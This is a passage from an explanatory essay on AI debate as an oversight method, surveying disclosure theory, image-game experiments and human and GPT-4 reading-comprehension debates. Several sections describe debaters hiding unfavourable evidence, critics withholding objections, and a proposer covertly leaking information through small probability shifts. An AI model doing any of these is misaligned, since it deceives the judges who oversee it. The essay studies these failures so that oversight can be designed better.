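Here h is the chance that the debater has any evidence, F is the chance that such evidence is too unfavourable to show, and m is the average belief that the hidden evidence would justify. So the judge's belief is an average of two cases, one in which the debater has no evidence and one in which it is hiding some. The debater shows any evidence that would convince the judge more than silence would, and hides the rest.

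As an invented example, suppose the judge starts at 50%, and any evidence the proposer has is equally likely to justify every level of belief between 0 and 100%. If there is a 50% chance that the proposer has evidence, it hides anything that would justify a belief below 41%, and the judge's belief after silence is also 41%. A letter that proves the report wrong would bring the judge down to 0%, so hiding it keeps the judge's belief 41 percentage points higher. If the judge is 90% sure that the proposer has evidence, belief after silence falls to 24%, and at 99% it falls to 9%. Scepticism about silence therefore works well only when the judge is nearly certain that the proposer has something to disclose.

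### What an opponent adds

A naive judge draws no conclusions from silence and believes whatever documents the debaters show. This is good enough when two opposed debaters both have the warehouse document, because the proposer shows it if the figure is 1 million and the critic shows it if the figure is 9 million. Milgrom and Roberts find that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic thinking. They also warn that competition isn't enough in general for a decision maker who lacks both.

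In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) state that the favourable result depends on somebody wanting the truth known, whatever it is. In AI debate, this means that at least one debater must have the deciding fact and gain by showing it. That debater must also have room to show the fact, which these models usually assume.

Gentzkow and Kamenica show how competition can fail when each party controls only the facts about itself. Two drug companies each choose whether to reveal how well their drug works. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given customer. Half the customers always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug has more than a 50% chance of working well for them. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of customers. If only one does, that company sells to 20% and its rival to 40%, because most customers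 learn that the first company's drug won't help them. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. Each company therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, and customers learn nothing.

The outcome changes if each company can also publish results about its rival's drug. Each would then want to do so, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium. This is a good argument for giving the critic access to the proposer's files, including the supplier's letter.

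Gentzkow and Kamenica's companies aren't in a zero-sum contest, since both do better if both reveal. Gentzkow and Kamenica also describe speakers who take turns and each keep quiet about something they would like known, because mentioning it would prompt the others to reveal more. If the reward is strictly zero-sum, two debaters who know all the facts can't both prefer silence to full disclosure. Buhl and colleagues worry that a critic could learn to withhold objections, which would remove that protection.

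In the model of Kartik and colleagues, where each party draws its evidence independently, an opponent does not make a debater reveal more of its own evidence when showing evidence is free. Each party hides exactly what it would have hidden if it were alone with the judge, so the opponent helps only by contributing its own evidence.

If showing evidence has a drawback for a debater, having an opponent makes the debater less willing to show it. In an AI debate, the drawback might be that a document uses up part of a tight word limit. A debater with a fairly favourable fact knows that staying silent will leave the judge too pessimistic about its side. But it also expects the opponent's evidence to bring the judge closer to the truth on average, so it gains less from showing the fact itself. As a result, the judge can end up worse off with two opposed parties than with one.

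A cost of hiding evidence has the opposite effect: each party discloses more when another party is present. Kartik and colleagues mention the 70 million dollar fine that the US road safety regulator imposed on Honda for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over eleven years. A developer could penalise a debater whenever a later audit finds that it hid the letter, but this requires somebody to find the letter eventually in at least some cases.

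### Two facts out of five

The remaining condition is that the debate has enough room for the evidence. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study a very small debate in which both sides know everything but can't show it all. In one example, two debaters dispute which of two television channels is better. A respected expert has written a report for each of the five weekdays, naming the better channel that day, and the correct answer is the channel named most often. Debater A argues for channel A and debater B for channel B. Both have all five reports, but the judge has time for only two in total. The debaters can't lie, and each can show only reports that favour its own side.

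There are 32 possible combinations of reports. Glazer and Rubinstein count the combinations in which the wrong side wins, assuming that the judge announces a rule in advance and both debaters then play as well as they can. A combination decided by chance counts as half an error.

If only A speaks, the judge could accept any two favourable reports. A would then win wrongly in all ten combinations where it has exactly two. The judge does better by requiring either two favourable reports from Monday to Wednesday or both from Thursday and Friday. If A is better on three days, at least two of them fall in the same group, so A never loses when it should win. It wins wrongly in only four combinations: Monday and Tuesday, Monday and Wednesday, Tuesday and Wednesday, or Thursday and Friday. No rule with a single speaker produces fewer than four errors.

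If the debaters each show one report at the same time, the minimum rises to five. Under one rule that achieves this minimum, A wins unless B's report is for a day next to A's, with Friday and Monday counting as neighbours. In ten combinations, B has to guess which day A will pick, and each side wins half the time.

If A speaks first and B replies, the minimum is three. This rule achieves it:

| A shows | B wins only by showing |
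|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose A is better on Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday, and shows Tuesday's report. B can win only by replying with a report in its own favour from Wednesday or Friday. It has neither, so it loses. The judge has seen one report in A's favour but can infer two more from B's failure to produce a winning reply. The rule gives the wrong result when A wins despite being better only on Monday and Tuesday, or only on Wednesday and Thursday, and when A loses despite being better on Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

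The order of speaking matters because B has to know what it is answering. If both debaters speak at once, B may fail to give a winning reply only because it guessed wrong about the other's argument. But when B speaks second, it knows which replies would win, so if it gives none of them, the judge can conclude that it doesn't have one.

A judge who reasons this way can draw different conclusions from exchanges that look equally balanced. If A shows Monday and B answers with Wednesday, the judge should be 75% sure that A is right, but if B answers with Thursday, the judge can be certain of it. In the equilibrium that Glazer and Rubinstein describe, when B can't win, it shows its earliest favourable report, so the judge can infer from B's choice of Thursday that Wednesday favours A.

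People seem to find such reasoning natural. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 people whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report was the better answer to Tuesday's, about 69% chose Wednesday. In another question, somebody shows that education has got worse in Bangkok, and the respondent has to pick one city where it has improved. Half of the 38 people chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78% of 62 people chose Brussels. These small surveys measured what people find persuasive, and didn't test whether judges who think this way reach more correct verdicts.

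The three-error rule would be hard to use in practice because the judge has to commit to an arbitrary-looking table that both debaters know. Glazer and Rubinstein also try a rule that people could state in ordinary language, under which a debater answers a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the Far East. It makes seven errors, while a single speaker with a similarly simple rule makes only four. Speaking in turn doesn't always help. In *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, Hu and Sobel (2018) find that, in a different model, sequential disclosure is no better than simultaneous disclosure.

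The most useful result for AI debate is in one of Glazer and Rubinstein's comments on their assumptions. Suppose A may name three days as favouring it without showing any reports, and B wins only if it can show that one of those days favours B. B can do this exactly when A's list is false, so the rule makes no errors, and the judge reads at most one report. A judge who can hear only two facts therefore does better by letting a debater make claims that its opponent could disprove than by accepting only claims that come with proof. This works because B has all five reports and needs only one to refute a false list.

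### Inferring how much evidence stays hidden

Glazer and Rubinstein's judge knows that there are five facts. When there are hundreds, a judge may still be able to infer which side has more of them. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine a politician who asks two economists whether past minimum-wage increases went with higher or lower productivity. One economist can cite 32 cases and the other only 8, but the politician doesn't know which economist has more and has time to check only four cases from each. Both can supply four genuine cases, so the politician can't tell which has more by counting the cases they present.

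Earlier work on rules for formal argumentation treated withholding arguments as manipulation to guard against. Here the limit forces both economists to leave evidence out, and the politician tries to measure how much evidence each had to choose from. To do this, the politician could announce a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. Name length has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some that fit.

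In a more exact version, the politician ranks all the possible sets of four cases at random, separately for each economist, and the higher-ranked set wins. The right economist's 32 cases form 35,960 sets of four, while the wrong economist's eight form only 70. The wrong economist therefore wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. If each economist could show only one case, the wrong one would win 8 times out of 40, or 20%.

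The politician can do even better if the economists know each other's evidence. Heckett and Conitzer's rule for this situation highlights about 0.45% of the sets at random. A highlighted set beats any set that isn't highlighted, and a coin toss decides in advance which of any two highlighted sets wins. The economist with 8 cases will usually have at most one highlighted set, while the other will have about 160 and can look for one that beats anything the opponent could play. The error is then at most 0.0035%.

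It also matters whether a debater knows which arguments its opponent has. In one of the paper's examples, there are only three possible arguments, and the side that should win can always win if it has one of them and can work out which one its opponent has. If it is given all three, it can no longer work this out, and the lowest possible error rises from zero to one in six. This is another reason to let debaters see each other's evidence.

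These low error rates depend on the correct side having more evidence to choose from. In the ministry's case, the critic is correct but has only one wrong entry to show, while the proposer can show thousands of correct ones. A rule that rewards having more evidence to choose from would favour the proposer, even though the one wrong entry invalidates the budget.

### How much silence tells the judge

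When one fact decides the question, the judge needs to know how likely the critic was to find that fact and show it. Suppose 50 of 100 reports are flawed, and the critic finds and shows the flaw in 20% of those. It exposes 10 flawed reports and stays silent on the other 40 and on the 50 sound ones, so 40 of the 90 unchallenged reports (44%) are flawed. If the critic's success rate were 95%, about 5% of the unchallenged reports would be flawed.

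In general, if a flaw exists with probability p, and the critic would find and show it with probability q, then after silence its probability is

p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p)

Put differently, silence multiplies the *odds* of a flaw by 1 − q. The table gives the chance that a flaw remains after the critic has said nothing:

| Chance of a flaw beforehand | q = 0.01 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.95 |
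|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 8.2% | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 49.7% | 44% | 33% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 89.9% | 88% | 82% | 31% |

An unanswered argument is weaker evidence when flaws are harder to find. A critic that can check 40 of the ministry's 4,096 entries has a q of about 0.01, so its silence should hardly affect the judge. For a letter that only the proposer has, q is zero. On the middle row, if a judge is 95% confident whenever the critic finds nothing, that confidence would be about right at q = 0.95, but at q = 0.2 the judge would be correct only 56% of the time.

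Search is only part of q. The critic must also recognise the flaw, have room to show it and choose to do so. Even honest human debaters didn't always manage this. If a critic finds 95% of flaws but has learned to withhold half of those it finds, q is 0.475, and a 50% chance of a flaw drops only to 34% when the critic reports none.

Running the debate again helps if the searches are independent. If ten independent critics, each with a q of 0.2, all find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 50% to about 10%. But if the ten critics are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the nine later searches may add almost no evidence to the first, leaving the chance near 44%.

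The judge usually doesn't know q. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* counts a passed check as evidence only if the check had a known chance of exposing a flaw, no matter how the model answers. For example, an organiser who checks a conference schedule against one of its J requirements, picked at random, has at least a 1/J chance of catching a faulty schedule. A critic's search has no such guarantee. Developers could estimate q by planting errors in reports and counting how many the critic exposes, but planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimate too high.

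The formula also assumes that a critic with nothing to show stays silent, and that the critic can't convince the judge of a flaw that doesn't exist. A critic whose reward depends on winning will probably always object to something. The judge then has to recognise that an objection has failed and treat it as silence, as in the television example, where the wrong reply counted as no reply. In prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the critic can at least express its doubts as probabilities, but only about claims the proposer has presented.

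### What truthful debaters can still choose

A debater may have many truthful ways to win, and its choice among them affects what else the judge comes to believe, even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about an unsafe bridge, in which the debater proves that the bridge is unsafe with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right answer about safety but also forms an impression of who is to blame, which nobody has debated.

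The opponent may know of evidence that points to a different cause, but showing it wouldn't change the verdict on the bridge. A zero-sum reward gives a debater a reason to supply missing facts only if they help it win.

Holland and colleagues study this in doubly-efficient debate, with a proposer that gives a probability for each step. The proposer also knows the answer to a second yes-or-no question, and shifts every probability slightly up for yes or down for no. If the shifts are small enough, an honest critic can't successfully challenge any single step, and the proposer wins about as often as it would without them. The information the transcript reveals about the second question grows in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the shift, up to a limit.

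This channel is slow. Even for the computations least sensitive to small errors, the guarantee that the proposer's chance of winning hardly changes covers only shifts below 1/2,400. With shifts of that size, and ignoring constants, the answer would take several million steps to come through clearly. The theorems also measure how much information gets out, not whether the judge ends up with a false belief. A debater that chooses which photographs of a bridge to show probably has much more influence than this channel allows, but the theorems don't measure that influence.

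As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the critic challenge a persistent drift as well as a single wrong step. The judge averages the differences between the proposer's probabilities and human judgements over the last W steps. For true claims, an honest proposer still wins at least 60% of the time, while one that uses a constant shift above a certain size wins at most one time in 150. That size shrinks with the square root of W, so a window of 10,000 steps catches shifts as small as 1/15,000. The judge must do more work to check a longer window, and the guarantee covers only shifts that stay in one direction. It is less clear how a judge would apply the test to the bridge, where each photograph is accurate and the bias lies in which ones the debater picked.

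## Experiments in which the judge sees a few parts of an image

Much of the theory assumes that each side picks the best evidence available to it. A computer can check this in a game where two debaters see a picture that the judge can't see and take turns uncovering small pieces of it, because the computer can list every piece and work out the best choice for each side. Nobody can check it in a debate held in words, because nobody can list all the possible arguments.

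Images also make a clean test because researchers can count the evidence and decide exactly how much of it the judge gets. A debater can't fake a piece or persuade with words, so it can mislead the judge only by choosing which pieces to show. Irving and colleagues used such a task in 2018 because language models were still too weak to argue. They wanted debaters that could think better than the judge, but had to settle for ones that only knew more.

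### Four or six pixels of a digit

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black. The judge was a small neural network already trained to recognise digits from four or six non-black pixels picked at random. Two debaters each named a digit, one of them correctly, then took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time. The winner was the debater whose digit the judge rated higher. A search program played both sides, trying 10,000 continuations before each move.

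| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar names no digit | Honest debater wins, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The win rates in the last column are more impressive than those in a two-sided contest usually are, because the program tried all nine wrong digits on every image and the honest debater had to beat each one.

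In the third column, the liar did not have to name a digit first. It won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could start by showing pixels that suggested a 3 and switch to an 8 if the honest debater's pixels made that easier. With four pixels, having to name a digit first cut the liar's success rate from about 40% to 15%.

The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of letting debaters reveal only non-black pixels. An honest debater facing a false 8 could have won by showing a black gap where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules didn't allow this, so the deciding evidence could be left out.

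The experiment had no consultancy comparison, which researchers introduced only in 2023. Irving and colleagues compared debate with random pixels. In debate, somebody selects the pixels and somebody else opposes that selection, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from having an opponent. Irving and colleagues suggested that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. If so, a single self-interested agent might also do quite well.

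They also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters could say anything, and each could reveal one pixel. The judge can also learn about pixels that nobody reveals. If a debater claims that a certain pixel is green and the opponent doesn't reveal it, the judge can take the claim as true, because the opponent could easily have won by revealing the pixel if the claim were false. The same reasoning applies to Glazer and Rubinstein's debater who names three weekdays without showing any reports. In informal games at OpenAI, the honest side tended to win.

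A player who tried the game several times found that some disputes were hard to settle with a single pixel. Whiskers are good evidence of a cat, but one pixel can hardly show that there are whiskers. Even when the debaters agreed on the colour of every pixel, they could disagree about what the pixels showed, for example whether a dark patch was a nose or chest fur. The shape of the pupils was about the only feature that could reliably be settled with one pixel.

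### Four cells out of thirty-six

In August 2026, an online post described a larger version of the digit experiment that included the missing comparison. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four, which gives 58,905 possible views of an image. They used three collections with ten classes each: the MNIST digits, pictures of clothing, and small colour photographs. They also made a "whitened" copy of each collection, for six variants in all. Whitening removes the simplest statistical differences between classes, so the judge has to rely on subtler patterns.

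The judge was again a small neural network. On MNIST, it recognised 60.6% of digits from four random cells. When it instead saw the four cells that made it most confident in the answer of a network that saw the whole image, it recognised 99.2%, the same as that network. On the other variants, cells chosen this way brought the judge to within 2.3 percentage points of the full-image network.

In this experiment's version of consultancy, the agent chooses its own answer, the one it can make the judge believe most strongly, and shows four cells to support it. In debate, the proposer names an answer, and then the proposer and the critic choose two cells each. Both play by minimax, in which a program works backwards from every possible end of the game and assumes that each side always makes its best available move. The researchers could compute this exactly because the judge was fixed.

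The researchers measure two kinds of accuracy. *Answer accuracy* is how often the consultant or proposer commits to the correct answer. *Judge accuracy* is how often the judge rates the correct answer highest after seeing the four cells. The two can differ, as when a proposer correctly says that a digit is a 7 but the critic's two cells lead the judge to think it is a 1. The researchers treat answer accuracy as the main measure because a developer who trains a system through debate will later use its answers without running the debate. Judge accuracy matters more to a developer who uses the verdict to accept or reject a particular report.

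### A frozen judge

In one set of experiments, the judge learned from random cells and then stayed fixed, or *frozen*, as in 2018. It treated the four cells in each debate as if they were random too. The table shows the results when the agents played as strongly as possible and took turns choosing one cell at a time.

| Images | Answer accuracy, average over all views | Answer accuracy, consultancy | Answer accuracy, debate | Judge accuracy, debate |
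|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 75.8% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 77.4% |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 64.3% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 42.9% |
| Photographs, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 33.3% |

Debate beats consultancy on answer accuracy in every row, by as much as 23 points. The consultant searches all 58,905 views for the one that makes the judge most confident in any answer, and that answer is often wrong. It was wrong on about half of the whitened clothing images.

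Debate looks less impressive next to the averages in the second column. To get these, the researchers averaged the judge's confidence over all possible views and took the answer with the highest average, without using a critic or selecting evidence. The judge makes different mistakes on different views, and many of them cancel out, which raises accuracy on MNIST from 60.6% for one random view to 93.5%. The accuracy of full-strength debate ranges from 4.0 points below that of averaging to 1.8 points above it.

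Averaging doesn't need every view either. In a side experiment with a slightly different judge, averaging 256 random views of whitened clothing images gave 64.4%, and averaging all 58,905 gave 64.6%. Processing 256 views takes a neural network little compute, but few people would want to look at 256 fragments of each picture.

On the ordinary digits, a consultant with no opponent reached 90.4%, so most of the improvement over a single random view didn't require an opponent. This result doesn't show how much the opponent contributed in the 2018 game, which had different rules and showed single pixels. But it suggests that comparing debate with random pixels overstates the benefit of debate.

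### Making the agents weaker

To see how these results depend on the agents' strength, the researchers also varied it using quantilization, an idea from Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the highest-scoring 10% of options in some trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take, whereas an ordinary optimiser takes the option with the highest score.

*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, explains the main guarantee. The expected harm from picking from the top 10% is at most ten times the expected harm from following the trusted distribution, because no option becomes more than ten times as likely. Suppose one view in a thousand would badly mislead the judge. Random selection would show such a view 0.1% of the time, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% at most 1% of the time, and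 a full optimiser possibly every time.

In the image experiment, the trusted distribution was a random choice of cells. The weakest consultant shows random cells and names the answer that does best on average over all views, which is the averaging method in the table. As the consultant gets stronger, its answer accuracy falls almost steadily on all six variants, by 3.1 points on the ordinary digits and up to 22.8 points on the whitened ones. When two equally strong agents debate, accuracy barely changes with their strength. At its best strength on each variant, debate beats the average over random views by 2.9 points on whitened clothing, 1.9 on digits and less than one point on the other four.

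The researchers conclude that the critic helps mostly by keeping the proposer away from the rare views that fool the judge. In these experiments, weakening a single consultant works about as well as adding an opponent, so the critic is especially useful if nobody can control how strong the agents are. The benefit in complexity theory is different, because there an opponent lets the judge settle questions that it couldn't settle with a single adviser.

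Judge accuracy, by contrast, rises at first on five of the six variants as the consultant gets better at finding informative cells, and falls only when the consultant is strong enough to exploit the judge's mistakes. When each method runs at its best strength, consultancy gives higher judge accuracy than debate on four variants, and debate's largest lead on the other two is 1.2 points.

A stronger critic also makes the judge worse at reading the picture, even though it usually makes the proposer's answer more reliable. The critic chooses its two cells to lower the judge's confidence in the proposer's answer, whether or not that answer is right. The proposer anticipates this and picks an answer that will hold up, which is usually the true one, but the judge gets two helpful cells and two unhelpful ones. The researchers suggest trying three cells for the proposer and one for the critic.

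Quantilizers aren't a very realistic model of weak debaters. A quantilizer chooses its moves partly at random but predicts the rest of the game perfectly, including how randomly everyone will play. People often debate badly because they don't foresee how the rest of the debate will go.

### When the critic has to name an answer

Against the frozen judge, the critic only attacked. In the rest of the experiments, the researchers compared three scoring rules:

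- The critic only attacks, trying to make the judge's confidence in the proposer's answer as low as possible. Since it never has to defend an alternative, criticism is cheap, and the judge may end up with too little confidence in correct answers.
- The critic names an answer of its own early, after hearing the proposer's and before anyone shows a cell. The proposer's score is the judge's confidence in the proposer's answer minus the judge's confidence in the critic's.
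- The critic names its answer last, when all four cells are visible. The score is the same difference.

Having the critic name a rival answer early has a serious flaw, because the critic can avoid losing by agreeing with the proposer. Suppose that the picture shows a 7, the proposer says so, and good play on both sides would lead the judge to give 60% to the 7 and 30% to the 1. The critic would lose by 30 points if it said 1. If it also says 7, the two confidences are the same number and the difference is zero. The critic therefore agrees, and the score stays at zero whichever cells they show, so neither side has any reason to show informative ones.

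The proposer can't avoid the problem this way if the critic names the rival answer last. Suppose the cells are uninformative and the judge gives 30% to 1 and 20% to the proposer's answer, 7. The critic then names 1 and wins by ten points. The proposer therefore has to show cells that make the 7 stand out. The critic can score zero only if the judge, after seeing the evidence, rates the proposer's answer at least as high as any other.

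Researchers could also forbid the debaters to agree. That works when the possible answers are ten digits, but for most real questions it's hard to tell whether two answers differ. A critic could rephrase the proposer's report and present it as a different answer. The original design by Irving and colleagues allowed both debaters to give the same answer, so the problem could come up in other debate experiments.

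### Judges trained on the game

A frozen judge is easy to mislead because it doesn't account for the fact that agents choose its evidence. The researchers therefore trained other judges on the game. At each step, the agents played their best against the current judge, and the researchers then adjusted the judge slightly towards the correct answer. The judge could therefore learn to interpret a cell chosen by the critic differently from one picked at random.

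In 2018, Irving and colleagues deliberately avoided training the judge together with the agents, because that requires the correct answers and debate is supposed to work when nobody has them. The 2026 researchers accept that their procedure isn't realistic. They use it because the theory assumes a judge limited only by computing power, so if debate helps only judges with correctable blind spots, it isn't helping for the reason the theory gives. This is a good way to test the mechanism, but human judges will continue to have blind spots, and a method that protects judges from them would still be valuable.

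These are the results on the ordinary digits, with each debater choosing its two cells at once:

| Method | Judge sees only the cells: judge accuracy | Answer accuracy | Judge also sees the answers: judge accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | – | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Debate, critic only attacks | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| Debate, rival named early | **58.4%** | 93.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
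| Debate, rival named last | 87.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

The flaw from the previous example explains the 58.4%. The proposer nearly always names the right digit, the critic often agrees, and the judge does no better than it does with random cells. The problem disappears when the judge can see the debaters' answers, presumably because it can then adopt the answer.

All the judges that could see the answers learned to do mostly that. They still had to penalise a false answer when the cells exposed it, because otherwise the agents would have had no reason to name the right one. But they hardly used the information about who had shown which cell, and their accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers shuffled it. Shuffling lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 87.0% for a judge that saw only the cells, with a critic that only attacked.

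No form of debate clearly beat consultancy. Debate's largest lead in the main runs was 0.8 points of answer accuracy, on whitened clothing, and a lead of about one point on the photographs was not statistically significant. On whitened clothing, consultancy reached 75.5% with a trained judge, compared with 50.6% with a frozen judge and a full-strength consultant. This comparison is rough because the two judges had different designs and the agents searched less thoroughly in the trained version, but training the judge seems to have removed most of the weakness that a critic had been compensating for.

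The comparison may be somewhat unfair to debate, however. To equalize search, the researchers allowed every method 1,296 trial plays per image. That covers 2.2% of the consultant's options, but only 0.37% of the possible plays in a two-turn debate and 0.09% of those in a four-turn debate. With trained judges, four-turn debates did clearly worse than two-turn debates, and the researchers found no clear explanation. Limited search may be part of the reason, since the two lengths had done about equally well with exact play against the frozen judge. More search did help the consultant, whose accuracy rose by three points in a side experiment when it went from 324 to 1,296 views.

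Training a judge can also go wrong. In one design, the judge only had to say whether the proposer's answer was correct, without choosing among the ten classes. The judge's training error fell steadily, while the proposers' accuracy dropped to chance, about 10%. Probably the proposers settled on wrong answers and the judge learned to identify them as wrong very accurately.

### When one cell decides

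The researchers' main caveat is that these images are full of evidence. Almost any four cells of a picture give some information about it, whereas random lines of a book seldom help with a specific question, and an average over many random lines may favour the wrong answer. The ministry's cost table is an extreme case, because four random entries out of 4,096 include the warehouse only about once in a thousand samples. A judge who averages over such samples would call the report sound whether or not the warehouse figure is right. Debate only just beat random evidence on images, but we can infer little from that about how it would do on a question like this one.

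There is some theoretical reason to expect debate to do well here. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* analyses a general version of the pixel game and proves that debate reaches the truth if the answer depends on no more facts than each debater can show. The honest debater can then show all of them, whatever its opponent does. An answer that depends on a single cell meets this condition. The proof also assumes that both debaters see everything and that the judge draws the right conclusion from whatever they reveal. The frozen judges clearly didn't meet the second assumption.

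*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that did use rare evidence, though without an opposing debater. The researchers trained one network to argue that an image contains a blue plus sign, whether or not it does, and another to judge whether the claim was true. The first network learned to send the location of the plus, or of the most plus-like patch if there was none, and the second learned to reject patches that only resembled a plus. The second network remained reliable even when the researchers froze it and optimised the messages to fool it. Unlike the frozen judge of 2026, it had trained with a partner that made false claims. Networks that had trained only with helpful partners were easy to fool.

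When one small patch settles the question and the agent can always find it, a sceptical judge may not need a critic. This resembles the economists' result that a sceptical judge can force a single well-informed party to disclose what it knows. An experiment with one deciding patch therefore wouldn't necessarily favour debate over consultancy.

None of these experiments test a search that fails. The image debaters saw the whole picture and could compare hundreds or thousands of plays before each game, while the ministry's critic has forty hours to search 4,096 entries. A closer test would use a picture with thousands of cells, put the deciding evidence in one of them, and let each debater inspect only a few dozen before the debate starts. Researchers could then measure how often the critic finds that cell, and whether the judge's confidence falls appropriately when the critic misses it.

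Arguments in words might also matter more than these games suggest. A judge with unlimited computing power could work out what any set of cells implies, so arguments help mainly when the judge's own reasoning limits its accuracy. The 2026 researchers tried a minimal substitute for verbal arguments, letting the agents attach a one-bit symbol to each cell. The agents mostly used the symbols to repeat the proposer's answer, and accuracy hardly changed.

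In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), models describe and argue about an image to a judge who sees none of it. A fluent model can mislead the judge by describing things that aren't in the image, and the paper suggests giving the judge a partial view in future work. The models could then still argue freely, but the judge would also have a few pieces of evidence that nobody can fake.

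## Experiments in which the judge cannot read the text

In hidden-text experiments, two debaters read a long story, and a judge who hasn't read it answers a question about it using only their arguments and the passages they quote. The debaters can argue about the evidence they choose, which they could hardly do in the image games.

Most of these experiments draw on QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about texts of around 5,000 words. The question writers read the whole text and gave each question four possible answers. Other people then tried the questions, some with unlimited time and some after only 45 seconds with the text. Debate researchers usually pick questions that the readers with unlimited time got right and most of those with 45 seconds got wrong. They keep only the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers found most tempting.

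The texts are mostly old science-fiction stories, so judges are unlikely to know the answer already. In 91% of cases in the 2023 human debates, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

Michael explains that researchers want to know whether debate would help people supervise systems that know more than anyone. They can't test this directly because nobody could mark the answers, so they use an artificial task that tests whether debate can bring someone who hasn't read the story up to the level of someone who has.

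The debaters have a much easier search than the ministry's critic because they can read all the evidence before they start. But they may overlook the deciding passage, it may be too long to quote, or a debater that benefits from leaving it out may do so.

### Two studies in which arguments didn't help

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for correct and incorrect answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quoted snippets of up to 250 characters each. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the material, including the story. Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the snippets. Adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy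 further. Workers who said they read the snippets were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

These writers never answered each other, so a second study added replies. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had ten writers write replies attacking the existing arguments, and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. With only the story and the snippets, the judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When they also had the arguments and replies, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Under a scoring scheme that rewarded abstaining when unsure, they were wrong about 13% of the time in both conditions. None of these differences was statistically significant.

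The reason may be that the comparison group already had quotations from both sides and a look at the story. The two studies therefore tested how much arguments help judges who already have evidence from both sides, not how much an opponent helps judges who would otherwise hear from one adviser. Bad writing probably wasn't the reason, since reviewers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

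### People who debated until the judge had heard enough

Michael and colleagues made that second comparison in 2023. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The judge never saw the story. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. A consultant could write twice as much per turn, so the judge could see the same amount of text per round in both formats. Judges could ask questions after each round and decided when to stop.

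The judges reached the right verdict in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The highest achievable accuracy was probably about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or wrong.

Judges in debates also needed less text. Debates ended after 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the story, while consultancies took four rounds and revealed 5.8%. Michael and colleagues measured how much the judge learned from each round in bits, where one bit takes the judge from 50% confidence in the right answer to certainty. Judges gained 0.09 bits from a round of debate and 0.01 from a round of consultancy. Seeing more of the story didn't help them when one side chose all the quotations. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

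When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with judges 78% accurate in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at deceiving judges. When GPT-4 was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% if it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges can spot a dishonest consultant from one clumsy lie but have no comparable sign that a consultant is honest.

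The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy in June, four months after the debates began, and some participants changed during the experiment. They used partial controls to check whether this mattered, but the p-value of 0.04 is close enough to the usual 0.05 threshold that even a small bias could affect whether the result is significant.

### Models that learned to persuade

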